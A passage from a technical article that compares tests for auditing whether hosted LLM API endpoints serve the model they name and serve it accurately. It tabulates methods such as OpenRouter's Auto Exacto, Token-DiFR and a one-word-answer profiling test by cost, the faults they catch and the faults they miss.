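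OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* documentation describes three signals: speed, the share of real requests with valid tool calls, and scores on a science test and an airline-booking test. A request counts as an error if any of its calls names an unknown tool or breaks the format the customer specified. This check would catch a booking ID returned as a number when the customer's tool requires text, but not a well-formed call with the wrong booking ID, which the airline test might catch.

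OpenRouter lowers an endpoint's priority if its benchmark score falls more than two standard deviations below a baseline. The baseline is the median score of the model's endpoints during roughly the first three weeks of testing, so a fault that most hosts share from the start will lower it. The baseline then stays fixed, so hosts can still fall below it if they all get worse later.

### The tests side by side

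| Test | What it compares | Access needed | Cost or workload | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint Accuracy Index | Correct answers on three tests | API and a trusted copy | About $9 for the long-document input alone, for gpt-oss-120b | Output caps, reduced reasoning, broken tool calls | Equally accurate substitutes, image faults |
| Model Equality Testing | Matching characters in sampled texts | API and samples from a trusted copy | Under $1 per audit | Substitution, quantization, watermarks | Faults that appear only in long responses |
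| Token-DiFR | Endpoint's tokens and a trusted copy's top choices | API at temperature zero and a trusted copy | About 500,000 output tokens per host | Quantization, wrong templates | Faults that appear only at other temperatures |
| Token Arena fidelity | Token probabilities | Probabilities from the endpoint and a standard | 1,024 prompts | Changed weights or software | Faults in the standard itself |
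| Ventor-QTest | Digit choices and long sequences | API and probabilities from a trusted API | $0.0033 for the digits; 10,000 reference calls for the sequences | Lasting and occasional shifts in output | Tool-calling and image faults |
| Forty Questions | One-word answers and 94 model profiles | API only, once the profiles exist | About $0.07 per endpoint | Substitution, missing reasoning | Output caps, tool-calling faults, unprofiled models |
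| gpt-oss compatibility test | Tool-call handling | API | Small enough for hosts to run themselves | Template and parser errors | Loss of accuracy elsewhere |
| Kimi Vendor Verifier | Task scores and tool decisions | API and Moonshot's results | About 15 hours on 16 processors | Wrong settings, image and tool-calling faults | Changes that leave the scores alone |
| Auto Exacto | Tool-call format, speed and two task scores | A router's traffic | Runs automatically for customers | Malformed calls, scores far below the baseline | Faults that most hosts share |

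Most customers should care more about accuracy than identity. Someone who automates bookings loses money when a call fails, but not when a model opens a sentence with a different word. The results for DeepSeek V4 Flash show how easily an identity test can flag services that do the customer's work equally well. A buyer can also weigh a drop in accuracy against price, but can't do that with a KL divergence of 0.2.

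Whether an endpoint serves the model it names matters more when the customer depends on behaviour that no benchmark measures. A researcher who publishes results for Llama 4 Maverick needs answers from that model, and even a more accurate substitute would make the paper wrong. A company may have checked a model's refusals or tone before approving it, and those checks would not cover a substitute. Even a customer who cares only about accuracy has chosen the model partly for its published results, and a substitute that matches it on three tests could do much worse on a fourth.

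Identity checks are cheap enough to run between the index's infrequent updates. At Parikh's cost per endpoint, asking all 103 endpoints in the index questions with one-word answers would cost about $7 a day. A sudden change in the answers would be a good reason to repeat the accuracy tests early. The checks probably wouldn't detect a host that lowered its output cap, though, because a one-word answer rarely needs enough reasoning to reach the cap.
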